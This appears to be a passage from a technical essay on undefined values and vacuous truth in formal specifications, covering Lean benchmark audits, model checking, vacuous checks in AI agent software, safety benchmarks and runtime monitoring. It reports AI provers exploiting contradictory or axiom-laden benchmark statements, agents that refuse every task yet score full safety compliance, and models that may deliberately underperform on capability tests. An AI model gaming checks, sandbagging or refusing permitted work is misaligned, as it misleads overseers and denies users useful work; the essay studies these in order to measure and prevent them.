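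The rewritten rule removes the division, like the version of the reactor's coolant condition that multiplies the limit by the flow. If the closing speed is positive, the two rules are equivalent, because we can multiply both sides of the original by the speed. They differ when the speed is zero or negative, and the rewritten rule is clearly better in the second and third rows because it always has a value and every tool gives the same one. Paulson's defense also applies fully to it, since a proof may divide by zero along the way without affecting a statement that contains no division.

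The last row shows that removing the division does not make the rule complete. Two cars that are touching and moving at the same speed satisfy 0 ≥ 0. Changing "≥" to ">" would catch this case but would still pass a gap of 1 cm at the same speed. The rule needs a second part:

gap ≥ 2 × closing speed, and gap ≥ minimum gap

The minimum gap is an engineering decision, and the original rule did not include one. This omission was hard to notice because touching cars failed the rule under Lean's convention. They failed for the wrong reason, since cars with a steady gap of 20 m also failed.

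### Is a third truth value worth the trouble?

Paulson objects that a three-valued logic treats formulas as calculations that a computer has to finish. He thinks this makes no sense because "mathematics and computation are different things". He also objects that users have to give up ordinary logic, including the law that "x = x" is always true, and get too little in return. Intuitionistic logic omits the law of excluded middle too, but it has attractive technical properties that Paulson thinks a three-valued logic lacks.

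One reply is that two-valued approaches also have drawbacks. Lovert argues that they force a specification writer to accept arbitrary values, learn more than one kind of equality, or prove definedness separately. The Logic of Partial Functions requires no assumptions about what 20/0 is. It also stays close to ordinary logic. Everything provable in it is also a theorem of ordinary logic, and a theorem of ordinary logic holds in it once we add the assumption that each of the theorem's parts has a value.

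*Logic with Partial Functions in CVC Lite*, which describes an automatic prover, defends a three-valued Kleene logic by a "principle of least surprise", under which a formula is undefined if it is unclear what truth value it should have in ordinary logic. An engineer will probably be less surprised to get "undefined" than "violation" for two cars at equal speeds.

CVC Lite also addresses the complaint about giving up ordinary logic. Lovert explains that the tool turns each three-valued question into two ordinary ones. It first checks a formula expressing the condition that the original always has a value, then checks whether the original is always true. The user gets a warning about undefined cases, and the prover works in two-valued logic throughout.

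Woodcock and Bandur (2012), in *Unifying Theories of Undefinedness in UTP*, use a similar idea to represent a three-valued statement as a pair of two-valued ones. For "z = x/y", the pair is

truth condition: x = y × z

definedness condition: y ≠ 0

The claim 3 = 6/2 is true because it meets both conditions: 6 = 2 × 3, and the divisor is not zero. The claim 2 = 6/2 meets only the second, so it is false. The claim 2 = 6/0 meets neither, so it is undefined. The claim 2 = 0/0 is also undefined because its divisor is zero, but it meets the first condition (0 = 0 × 2), so anyone who checked only that condition would accept it.

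Woodcock and Bandur wanted to let people combine tools that treat undefined values differently. Even within VDM, one tool uses the Logic of Partial Functions while another, Overture, evaluates from left to right, so the two can give different results for a rule that begins with a division, like the reactor's shutdown rule. They work out conditions under which a theorem from one logic also holds in another, so that a team doesn't have to prove everything twice.

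Paulson's objection seems stronger for mathematics than for safety rules. A mathematician usually knows which denominators can be zero and rules those cases out. In a specification, an undefined value in a situation that can occur is evidence of a missing case, and totalisation removes that evidence. But two ordinary checks can provide the same warning without requiring the author to reason in a three-valued logic.

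### An audit of Lean benchmarks

Arbitrary values also affect benchmarks for AI systems that prove theorems. A typical benchmark contains mathematical problems translated from English into Lean. An AI system writes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that the proof establishes the Lean statement. The kernel doesn't check that the statement means the same as the original problem, so the score may be less trustworthy than it looks.

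Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five such benchmarks in 13 variants, with about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 come with a machine-checked certificate that something is wrong. (One passage says 399, but the counts for the 13 variants add up to 398.)

Division by zero is the largest category, with 1,518 findings. For each division, the checker tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the denominator is not zero, and reports a finding if it cannot. It recognizes indirect guards, such as an assumption that the denominator is positive. It can miss a guard inside the definition of a type, so a finding is a warning rather than a confirmed error. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 warnings about division and similar operations in one benchmark, the operation had no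 guard in 42 of them.

The totals also count some problems several times, because many variants are copies or corrected versions of the same benchmark. The table uses one variant of each:

| Benchmark | Problems | All findings | Division by zero | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 1,127 | 141 |
| miniF2F (one of seven variants) | 488 | 193 | 45 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 13 | 5 |
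| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 81 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |

The count is 1,267 division warnings for 6,844 problems, and a problem can have more than one. These figures are rough. For ProverBench, another table in the paper lists 187 division warnings instead of 81, and an AI filter reduced the 187 to 142.

The certified findings are more reliable, but many do not involve division. The checkers found 199 cases, all in ProverBench, in which a file declares an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An AI system could "prove" such a statement by citing it. In another 79 cases, they found a counterexample, which shows that the Lean statement is false.

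One of the paper's examples shows how totalisation can make a correct answer impossible to prove. A problem asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the quantity t² − 12t + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where 4 − 24 is 0, so the total is 180. In that version the quantity is 180 on all six days, so no system can prove that it is 160 on day 2.

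Unprovable problems lower benchmark scores because they count toward the total but can't be solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the original versions. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The sample is small and covers several kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how much division by zero alone affects scores.

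Other faults raise scores by making a problem easier than the original. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet that repairs weakened statements, the scores fell. These faults can partly offset the ones that lower scores, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the individual problems are sound.

The easiest problems to prove are vacuous theorems, whose assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so such a theorem is true whatever its conclusion is. An early version of CombiBench included a problem about an endless sequence of letters that repeats every N letters and not at any shorter interval. The Lean version assumed that the sequence does not repeat at any interval below N, but it mistakenly included 0 among those intervals. Every sequence repeats at an interval of 0, because each letter is the same as itself.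 The assumptions were therefore impossible to satisfy, and an AI model wrote a valid proof that used the contradiction and ignored the actual problem. Requiring the shorter interval to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

### A weaker statement that looks right

A statement can be true and non-vacuous and still be wrong. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin et al., 2026) describes a Lean library that AI agents wrote from a human text. One lemma says, roughly, that if a space V has more dimensions than a finite-dimensional space U, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in U. The agents counted dimensions with a standard Lean function that returns 0 when the number is infinite.

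Suppose U is a line and V has infinitely many dimensions. The original lemma applies, because one is less than infinity. In the Lean version, the condition is 1 < 0, which is false, so the lemma does not apply. The Lean version would not give a user a wrong result, but it provides no guarantee for the infinite-dimensional spaces that the original lemma covers.

As an automatic safeguard against vacuous theorems, an agent must give, for each statement in the library, one example in which the assumptions hold and one in which they don't. The faulty lemma would have passed this check because its assumptions hold for many finite-dimensional spaces. Clason and colleagues replaced the function with one that can represent infinite dimensions.

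This case is difficult for Paulson's defense because the arbitrary value affects a statement in which nothing looks undefined. The dimension of an infinite-dimensional space is a legitimate mathematical notion, and only someone who knows Lean's convention would suspect that Lean sets it to 0. Clason and colleagues conclude that a reviewer has to know the arbitrary value of every function in a statement to read the statement correctly.

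They now define each new function only where it has a natural value, and add assumptions to their statements to exclude the arbitrary values of older functions. This makes the proofs longer, which used to be a strong argument for totalisation. The extra length matters less to them because AI agents write the proofs, while people still have to read the statements.

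## Safety rules that hold because they never applied

If an agent takes no risky actions, the approved share of its risky actions is 0/0. But the rule "All risky actions were approved" is still true in classical logic, so a program that checks the rule will report a pass. This is called vacuous satisfaction. An agent that took forty risky actions and got approval for each one would also pass, so the result alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

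### Why an empty rule counts as true

In classical logic, "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. General rules depend on this, though it can look arbitrary in a single sentence. "Every number divisible by 4 is even" means that, for each number n, if n is divisible by 4, then n is even. Both halves are false when n is 3, and only the first is false when n is 6. If either instance counted as false, it would refute an obviously correct rule.

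"All risky actions were approved" means that if any action in the log was risky, somebody approved it. Only an unapproved risky action can make this false, so it is true of a log with no risky actions.

If a statement about all risky actions counts as true when there were none, a log with no risky actions satisfies both "All risky actions were approved" and "All risky actions were unapproved". Strawson held instead that "All John's children are asleep" presupposes that John has children, so if he has none, the sentence is neither true nor false. A third reading makes the existence of cases part of the claim: "There were risky actions, and all of them were approved."

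| Log | Classical reading | Strawson's reading | "There were some, and all were approved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 risky actions, 5 approved | T | T | T |
| 5 risky actions, 4 approved | F | F | F |
| No risky actions | T | U | F |

The classical reading gives the right answer if the question is whether the agent broke the rule. Strawson's reading fits the summary of a safety report better, because someone who reads "All risky actions were approved" will assume there were some risky actions. A defender of classical logic can reply that the sentence is true but misleading. On either view, the report should say that the agent took no risky actions.

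However, Strawson's reading can give inconsistent results when a program combines verdicts. Suppose an agent takes five risky actions in the morning, all approved, and none in the afternoon. The morning's verdict is T and the afternoon's is U, so the combined verdict is U under the strong, middle and weak tables. But when applied to the whole day's log, Strawson's reading gives T. The third reading does worse, because it gives F for the afternoon and therefore F for the combination. The classical reading gives T for both halves and for the day. Counts also add up correctly, because 5 out of 5 and 0 out of 0 make 5 out of 5. A monitoring program can therefore use the classical verdict, as long as it also stores the number of times the rule applied.

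### How a model checker finds a vacuous pass

Model checking is a way to verify hardware and software in which a program examines every possible run of a model of the system. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A standard example is "Every request is eventually granted", or

always (request → eventually grant)

A system that never issues a request satisfies this rule even if the part that grants requests doesn't work.

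Vacuity covers more than false "if" clauses. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula holds and some part of it does not affect the result, as *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, restates the definition. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that a part does not affect the result if any other formula could replace it without changing whether the whole formula holds.

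Nobody has to try every replacement. For the request rule, the check goes as follows:

1. Check the original rule. If it fails, the model checker has found a real violation.
2. Replace "eventually grant" with "false", which is the hardest replacement to satisfy. The rule becomes "always (request → false)", meaning that no request ever occurs.
3. Check the new rule. If it holds, the original would hold with any replacement for "eventually grant", because nothing is harder to satisfy than "false". The pass is vacuous.
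4. If the new rule fails, look at the run that breaks it. This run contains a request. Since the original rule holds in every run, the run also contains a grant after the request. It is a witness that the system exercised the rule.
5. Do the same for "request". Here the hardest replacement is "true", because the rule then demands a grant whether or not there is a request.

The table applies these checks to four designs:

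| Design | Original rule | "No request ever occurs" | "There is always another grant to come" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never issues requests or grants | T | T | F | Vacuous: the grant part doesn't matter |
| May issue requests, and grants only those | T | F | F | Not vacuous |
| May issue requests, but issues grants in turn regardless | T | F | T | Vacuous: the request part doesn't matter |
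| Sometimes ignores a request | F | – | – | Violation |

The third design may be what the engineer wanted, since some systems give every user a turn without being asked. So a vacuous pass is a reason to check the rule and the design, not a fault in itself.

Testing a part of the formula that occurs only once takes about one extra run of the model checker. A part that occurs several times can be much harder to test, because there may be no single hardest replacement. In "If the door is open, the door is eventually open", replacing "the door is open" with "false" makes the second half harder to satisfy but also makes the "if" clause false. *LASA* restates theorems that the general problem is co-NP-complete for one common temporal logic, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases.

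Beer and colleagues, who developed an early version of the check, reported that in their experience about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* quotes this figure and their claim that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem in the design, the specification or the modeled environment. The 20% is a rule of thumb for designs before engineers have fixed anything, so it is not an estimate for finished hardware.

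Beer and colleagues' method covered a limited class of formulas and a restricted kind of vacuity. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) extended it to CTL*, a much larger temporal logic, and tested whether every part of a formula affects the result. This catches cases like the third design. But Beer and colleagues used a narrower definition of vacuity when they concluded that every vacuous pass is a problem, so that conclusion is less safe under the broader one.

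Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argue that every use of a model checker should include a vacuity check. The checker usually produces an example of what went wrong when a rule fails, but it may give nothing to inspect when a rule passes. Vacuity is also a problem when software builds a system automatically from a specification, because an incomplete specification can produce a system its designer did not intend. *Synthesizing Non Vacuous Systems* proposes a method of searching for systems that satisfy the specification without making part of it irrelevant.

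Some commercial tools for verifying smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, use a simpler version of the check. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes adding the statement "assert false" to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reached that statement, usually because the rule's assumptions contradict one another. Certora warns that passing this check is not a good measure of coverage, because it shows only that at least one input reaches the rule's assertions, not that the rule covers many important situations.

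### Vacuous checks in software that runs AI agents

Software that runs AI agents often has a check, called a gate, that decides whether a task is finished. If the work fails, the agent tries again until the work passes or the agent runs out of attempts. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a gate vacuous if its condition holds when the work it should examine is absent or empty. For instance, "Every dataset's license is on the approved list" holds when there are no datasets.

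They examined their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which included legal, financial, clinical and software work. For 57 of the tasks, they started with finished work that the gate had accepted, altered it mechanically, and recorded whether the gate noticed. Some alterations made the work useless and others left it acceptable. AI agents wrote a further 38 harmful alterations for ten tasks. The gates had already passed review and shipped, but the tests exposed 47 defects:

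| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted bad work | 20 |
| It still accepted bad work after a partial repair | 14 |
| It reported that it could not judge work it should have rejected | 11 |
| It rejected good work | 2 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as cases of vacuity, but only 34 are wrong passes, because the last two rows don't count as such. The number can't be converted into a share of gates, because a gate can have more than one defect and a partly repaired gate could appear in both of the first two rows.

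After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 harmful alterations, but this is weak evidence of quality because the same alterations had guided the repairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of alteration on 54 tasks. The gates accepted 14 of 60 harmful alterations, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%. Ten of the 14 were clear cases of an "every" rule applied to an empty collection. The 23.3% is a share of altered pieces of work, so it doesn't mean 23.3% of the gates were vacuous.

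The researchers also searched the 2,811 test functions for their own software. In 14 of them (0.5%), every assertion was about the members of a collection that might be empty. Three of the 14 were security tests, including one for the rule that no tool accepts a file path. All three still passed when the researchers turned off the code that registers tools, leaving no tools to test. The first version of their search program found tests that check each item in turn, but missed tests that collect violations in a list and then assert that the list is empty, which also pass when there are no items.

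All 38 alterations by AI agents were harmful, so there was no good work for the gates to reject, and the number of wrong rejections was 0 out of 0. In the results table, Bhardwaj and colleagues entered "not measured" instead of 0, which would also have been vacuous.

The study shows that vacuous checks can survive review in working agent software, but not how common they are elsewhere. The same team chose the tasks, wrote the gates, designed the mechanical alterations and tested no other agent framework. Bhardwaj and colleagues present the measuring method, rather than the rate, as their contribution.

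### An agent that refuses everything

The same fault can affect a whole safety benchmark. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which describes a method for making web agents safer, gives formulas for three scores. For each of N tasks, Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is 1 if the agent complied with the security policy and 0 otherwise:

completion = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

policy compliance = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

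completion under policy = (C₁P₁ + C₂P₂ + … + C_NP_N) / N

An agent that refuses every task scores 100% on policy compliance and 0 on the other two metrics. All three scores are defined, because their denominator is the number of tasks. The problem is that the agent gets full marks for compliance on tasks where it did nothing.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 60% of the core benchmarks it reviewed measure only unsafe behavior. Such benchmarks can't distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests that could have harmful consequences, runs each task five times. Its safety score is the share of tasks in which none of the five attempts includes a violation, so an agent that always stopped to ask the user for a decision would score 100%.

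*BARC-Bench* defines separate outcomes for completing a task safely and for deferring to the user. It deliberately focuses on violations, on the grounds that even one can do serious damage. That is a sensible way to measure danger, but anyone using the score to choose an agent also needs a measure of usefulness.

### Counts, minimums and task completion

There are three main remedies: report how often the rule applied, require a minimum number of applicable cases, or report task completion alongside safety. They solve different problems. Suppose four agents attempt the same 100 tasks, with no more than one risky action in any task:

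| Agent | Tasks completed | Risky actions | Violations | Completed under policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds safe routes | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always asks first | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Usually asks first | 80 | 40 | 4 | 76 |

The first three agents have the same number of violations, so a report needs both the number of risky actions and task completion to tell them apart. The number of risky actions shows that only the third agent has demonstrated that it asks for approval, but it doesn't distinguish the agent that refuses everything from the one that finds safe routes. Task completion distinguishes those two, but it doesn't show that the agent that finds safe routes has never had to ask.

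A minimum number of cases prevents a rule from passing on too little evidence. If an agent commits no violations in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system breaks a rule in none of n applicable cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 45% for n = 5, 7% for n = 40 and 5% for n = 59. The bound approaches 100% as n approaches 0, so a vacuous pass, in which the rule never applied, does not rule out any violation rate. A tester who wants to rule out a rate above 5% therefore needs at least 59 applicable cases with no violations, and more if some of them are near copies of one another.

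But a minimum can fail acceptable work. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired some gates by requiring the relevant items to be present, and note that too high a minimum makes a gate reject legitimate results. In an agent test, requiring a minimum number of risky actions would fail the agent that finds safe routes, although it may be the best of the four. It is better to require a minimum number of situations in which a careless agent would break the rule, because the tester controls that number and an agent can't change it by behaving well.

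Some benchmarks create these situations in pairs. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), each task has a risky version and a harmless one that differ in a single fact, such as whether somebody has given approval. The benchmark runs the same choice of actions in both and separately records violations and safe completions in the risky version and successes in the harmless one. An agent that does nothing has no violations, but it also has no safe completions or successes.

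*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests what agents do when evidence is missing, using 300 pairs of unsafe and safe tasks. It acknowledges that an agent that always refuses can get the maximum score on one of its safety measures, so it also reports how often the agent completes the safe task by permitted means, and counts stopping on that task as a false abstention. This identifies agents that refuse everything without penalizing caution on the unsafe task.

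*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), which *HarmonyGuard* also uses, tests web agents on business tasks and shows how much a combined score can change the results. Three open-source agents completed an average of 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% within the policies, so about 62% of the completed tasks complied. For an agent that refused everything, that share would be undefined (0/0), while its completion under policy would be 0.

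Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Additional policies give an agent more ways to fail, but the two groups contained different tasks, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

A combined score also hides how often an agent breaks policy. An agent that completes 15 of 100 tasks within policy and declines the other 85 scores 15% on completion under policy. So does an agent that completes the same 15 and breaks a policy on each of the other 85. The second agent is far more dangerous, so completion under policy should not replace the number of violations.

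### When never applying is compliance

Some vacuous passes are correct. The rule "Never delete a customer's file without approval" only prohibits an action, so an agent that deletes nothing has fully complied with it. It would be a mistake to fail this agent for lack of evidence, or to require it to delete files before it can pass.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this when they tried their new alterations. The gates at first seemed to have wrongly accepted 21 of 67 harmful changes, but when the researchers compared each case with the task's stated requirement, they found that the gate had been right in seven of them. One rule prohibited fixed waiting times in tests. The alteration had emptied the tests, removing the waiting times along with everything else, so the altered work did comply. The researchers removed the seven cases from both counts, which produced the 14 out of 60.

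This defense covers only what the agent did. If the agent deleted nothing, then "the agent deleted nothing without approval" is true, and a count of 0 violations is accurate. But the same log provides no evidence for "the agent asks before it deletes files", which is a claim about how the agent behaves when it has a reason to delete something.

The distinction matters most for rules about emergencies. A building may have the rule "If the fire alarm sounds, the doors unlock". A year without an alarm doesn't break the rule, but it also doesn't show that the doors would unlock. The owner has to hold a drill to find out. For an agent, the equivalent of a drill is a test environment that gives it a reason to delete a file whose loss would do no harm.

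## Acting on an undefined or inconclusive verdict

A safety verdict can be true, false or undetermined, but there are often only two possible actions, such as braking or not braking, or releasing an AI model or holding it back. For example, the owner of a building with untested fire doors has to decide whether to let people in tomorrow without knowing whether the doors would unlock.

### Two defaults

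Someone has to choose a default for when there is no verdict. One option is to take the protective step, such as braking, unless the situation is shown to be safe. The other is to take it only if the situation is shown to be unsafe. The two differ only when the verdict is undetermined, so choosing between them is like choosing whether U counts as a designated value.

| Actual situation, with no verdict | Act unless shown safe | Act only if shown unsafe |
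|---|---|---|
| Safe | Needless action | No error |
| Dangerous | No error | Missed danger |

Let N be the cost of a needless action, M the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability of danger when there is no verdict. Acting costs (1 − p)N on average and not acting costs pM, so acting is cheaper when

p > N / (N + M)

Neither stopping nor continuing is the right default for every system. Suppose a delivery robot's camera fails, a needless stop costs $10, and hitting someone costs $100,000. The robot should stop whenever the chance that someone is in its way is above about 0.01%. For a car on a highway, braking hard can cause a crash. If a needless stop therefore costs $20,000 on average, and hitting someone still costs $100,000, the threshold rises to about 17%.

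The probability p may be quite different from the overall rate of danger. A camera that fails mostly in fog gives no verdict when driving is most dangerous.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Runtime monitoring means checking a system against a rule while the system is running. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explains that the result may be inconclusive because the monitor has seen only the beginning of a run that can continue indefinitely. The usual solution is to consider every way the run could continue. The verdict is true (T) if every continuation satisfies the rule, false (F) if none does, and inconclusive (?) otherwise. A verdict of T or F is final. This method is supervaluation with possible futures in place of truth values.

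Suppose an alarm sounds in a moving car at 0 seconds. The table applies three rules to what happens next.

| Time | Speed | "Never exceed 50 km/h" | "Eventually stop" | "Stop within 10 seconds of this alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 km/h | ? | ? | ? |
| 6 s | 52 km/h | F | ? | ? |
| 11 s | 20 km/h | F | ? | F |
| 15 s | 0 km/h | F | T | F |

A single reading can refute the first rule, but nothing can confirm it while the car may still drive on. The second rule can be confirmed but not refuted, because a car that has not stopped yet may stop later. The third rule can be confirmed or refuted because it has a deadline, and the verdict would have been T if the car had stopped at 8 seconds. But a rule about every future alarm could only be refuted, because another alarm could always follow.

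Some rules can be neither confirmed nor refuted. For example, "Every request is eventually granted" can't be refuted because a late grant may still arrive, and can't be confirmed because a new request may always follow. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 43 of 97 formulas based on common specification patterns always give an inconclusive verdict.

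The rule "act unless shown safe" works only if finite evidence can confirm the safety condition. A monitor cannot confirm that a car will never exceed 50 km/h, so a car that must brake until it gets that confirmation cannot drive. "A reading from the past second was below 50 km/h" is a condition that a monitor can confirm.

A monitor can reach some verdicts earlier if it uses knowledge of the system to rule out some continuations. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. According to a model of its design, the rover must return to the entrance and abort its mission if it measures high radiation. After such a reading, the monitor can give F for "The rover will complete its mission" without waiting for the rover to abort.

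That verdict depends on the rover following the model. If the rover does something the model excludes, the model allows no continuations, so every rule holds vacuously and the definition alone would give T for any rule. Ferrando and colleagues prevent this by first checking each event against the model and reporting "rejected" if it doesn't fit. A rejection means only that the monitor can no longer predict what the rover will do, not that the rover broke the rule.

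Fischer proposes replacing the inconclusive verdict with T or F and a confidence score. The method assumes that the system moves at random among a finite number of states, and that the monitor is given a lower limit on the probability of any possible step. Under these assumptions, the verdict is certain to become correct eventually, and the confidence then grows without limit. But an early verdict may be wrong, so an engineer must decide how much confidence is enough to act on.

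### A fourth verdict

An inconclusive verdict doesn't show whether the system would have satisfied the rule if the run had ended now. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use four verdicts that do:

| Verdict | Result if the run ended now | Could it still change? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Satisfied | No |
| Currently true | Satisfied | Yes |
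| Currently false | Not satisfied | Yes |
| False | Not satisfied | No |

If a car has stayed below 50 km/h and is still moving, the rule "Never exceed 50 km/h" is currently true and the rule "Eventually stop" is currently false. A monitor with three verdicts would report both as inconclusive. Distinguishing currently true from currently false is useful if the run might be cut short, because it shows which rules the car would leave unfulfilled.

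Donnelly and colleagues use the verdicts to reward AI agents in training. "True" and "currently true" both lead to a final success state, and "false" leads to a final failure state. This mapping works for tasks with a goal to reach. Under a rule like "Never exceed 50 km/h", however, the agent would reach the success state at the first reading below the limit, so a run under such a rule should count as a success only when it ends.

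### A monitor for air traffic control

Air traffic controllers give pilots spoken instructions, and pilots must repeat the safety-related parts. Luvini, Longo and colleagues built a monitor that transcribes radio messages, uses a language model to identify the instructions and replies, and compares them with data on the aircraft's movements (*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

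One of its rules gives a pilot 30 seconds to read back an instruction to descend. While that time is running and no readback has arrived, the verdict is inconclusive, and the monitor reports it as "not yet violated". This is the "act only if shown unsafe" default. It seems right here, because earlier alerts would distract controllers with warnings about readbacks that were about to arrive.

A missed readback produces no event, so if the monitor rechecked its rules only when it received new data, the verdict could remain inconclusive long after the 30-second deadline. Luvini and colleagues solve this by adding an empty observation at the current time, which lets the monitor detect that the deadline has passed.

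The deadline determines how much time is left to act. The international rules behind the monitor mostly don't set one, but they give pilots five seconds to respond to an order from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which 71 people died. One aircraft's system ordered a climb at 21:34:56 while the aircraft was descending. The monitor reported a violation at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision. With a 30-second deadline, it could not have reported the violation until six seconds before the collision.

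To test the monitor on real traffic, the researchers marked every violation in three busy hours at an airport near Pittsburgh without looking at the monitor's output, and found 12. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Language model | Violations found | False alarms | F1 | Median time to interpret a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (Qwen3.8-27B) | 11 of 12 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.6 s |
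| Smaller (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8 of 12 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.3 s |

The paper's headline F1 of 0.85 comes from the larger model, which Luvini and colleagues recommend for reviewing recordings. They recommend the smaller one for live use, though it would have missed a third of these violations. The sample is also small, so finding 11 of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

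The monitor gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial situations that tested its logic, so the errors on real traffic probably came from interpreting speech. The software discards messages it can't interpret. If a discarded message is a readback, the monitor waits 30 seconds and then reports a violation, which turns a missing value into F.

### How code chooses a default by accident

Programmers often choose a default without realizing it. In standard floating-point arithmetic, every ordered comparison with NaN (<, ≤, > or ≥) is false. Two versions of a braking rule with a limit of 50 km/h can therefore behave differently:

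| Speed reading | "If speed > 50, brake" | "Unless speed ≤ 50, brake" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 60 | Brakes | Brakes |
| NaN | Does nothing | Brakes |

The first version brakes only if the speed is shown to be unsafe, and the second brakes unless the speed is shown to be safe. A programmer who simplifies the second into the first changes how the car responds to a broken sensor, and tests with ordinary speeds won't reveal the change. Some compiler settings also speed up arithmetic by assuming that NaN never occurs, so even the second version may fail to brake. It is safer to test for NaN explicitly before the comparison and to specify what the car should do when it finds one.

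A similar gap in checking may explain a well-known crash in October 2020, when a driverless car from a team at the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology started a lap in the Roborace series and immediately steered into a concrete wall. The most detailed explanation comes from Reddit comments by someone who said they were one of the team's engineers. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes the comments at length.

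According to the engineer, the failure began earlier, while a human was driving the car to the start line. The steering signal became NaN, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car got permission to start, it accelerated normally. Engadget's *Roborace engineer explains why a driverless racecar drove into a wall* (2020) adds that the planned path was good and the controller tried to steer left, but the car did not respond.

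The NaN was visible on the team's monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators usually looked only at the failure indicators, which were all green. The team had written checks for the failures it considered more common, and Stumpf reports that these checks validated only valid numbers. A green indicator therefore meant only that no check had found a fault, and a signal could still be invalid.

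The engineer suggested, but did not establish, that a short spike in the controller's inputs had caused the problem. The press accounts don't trace the NaN to a particular calculation, such as a division by zero. The Next Web (2020) notes that this person was only "claiming to be" an engineer on the team, and that the team principal had told broadcasters the cause was not immediately clear.

It is also unclear how a NaN became a full turn to the right. Car Throttle's *Roborace Autonomous Car Crashes Into Wall Immediately After Setting Off* quotes an explanation that the car read it as "a normal number, albeit a very large one". Ordinary code can easily have this effect. For example, a program might keep a steering angle between −30 and 30 degrees with

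min(max(angle, −30), 30)

The team used MATLAB for its controller, and MATLAB's max ignores NaN by default, so an angle of NaN would become −30, a full turn to one side. The published accounts don't show that the car used this formula.

### When a test can't rule out a dangerous capability

AI developers face the same choice of default when they test whether a model has a dangerous capability. The claim "The model can break into a well-protected system" is like "The car will eventually stop". One successful break-in confirms it, but failed attempts never quite refute it, because a better prompt or better tools might have worked. "Ruling out" a capability must therefore mean that the model still failed after a specified amount of effort, since otherwise no model could pass under "act unless shown safe".

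OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. At the Critical threshold, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

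The framework also covers models that may deliberately underperform on tests. Evaluators must either elicit the model's real ability or use "a conservative upper bound" on it. Using the upper bound is like replacing missing test scores with the maximum score, except that here a high score leads to restrictions.

OpenAI applied similar caution to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model was High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI treated it as High because the company could not rule that out. As a result, automated monitors sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, predicts that this will affect only a very small share of traffic.

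The next case concerned the higher threshold. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Work that met the requirements could continue. Whether this partial pause satisfied the framework depends on whether the new requirements met the Critical standard that the framework says must be in place first.

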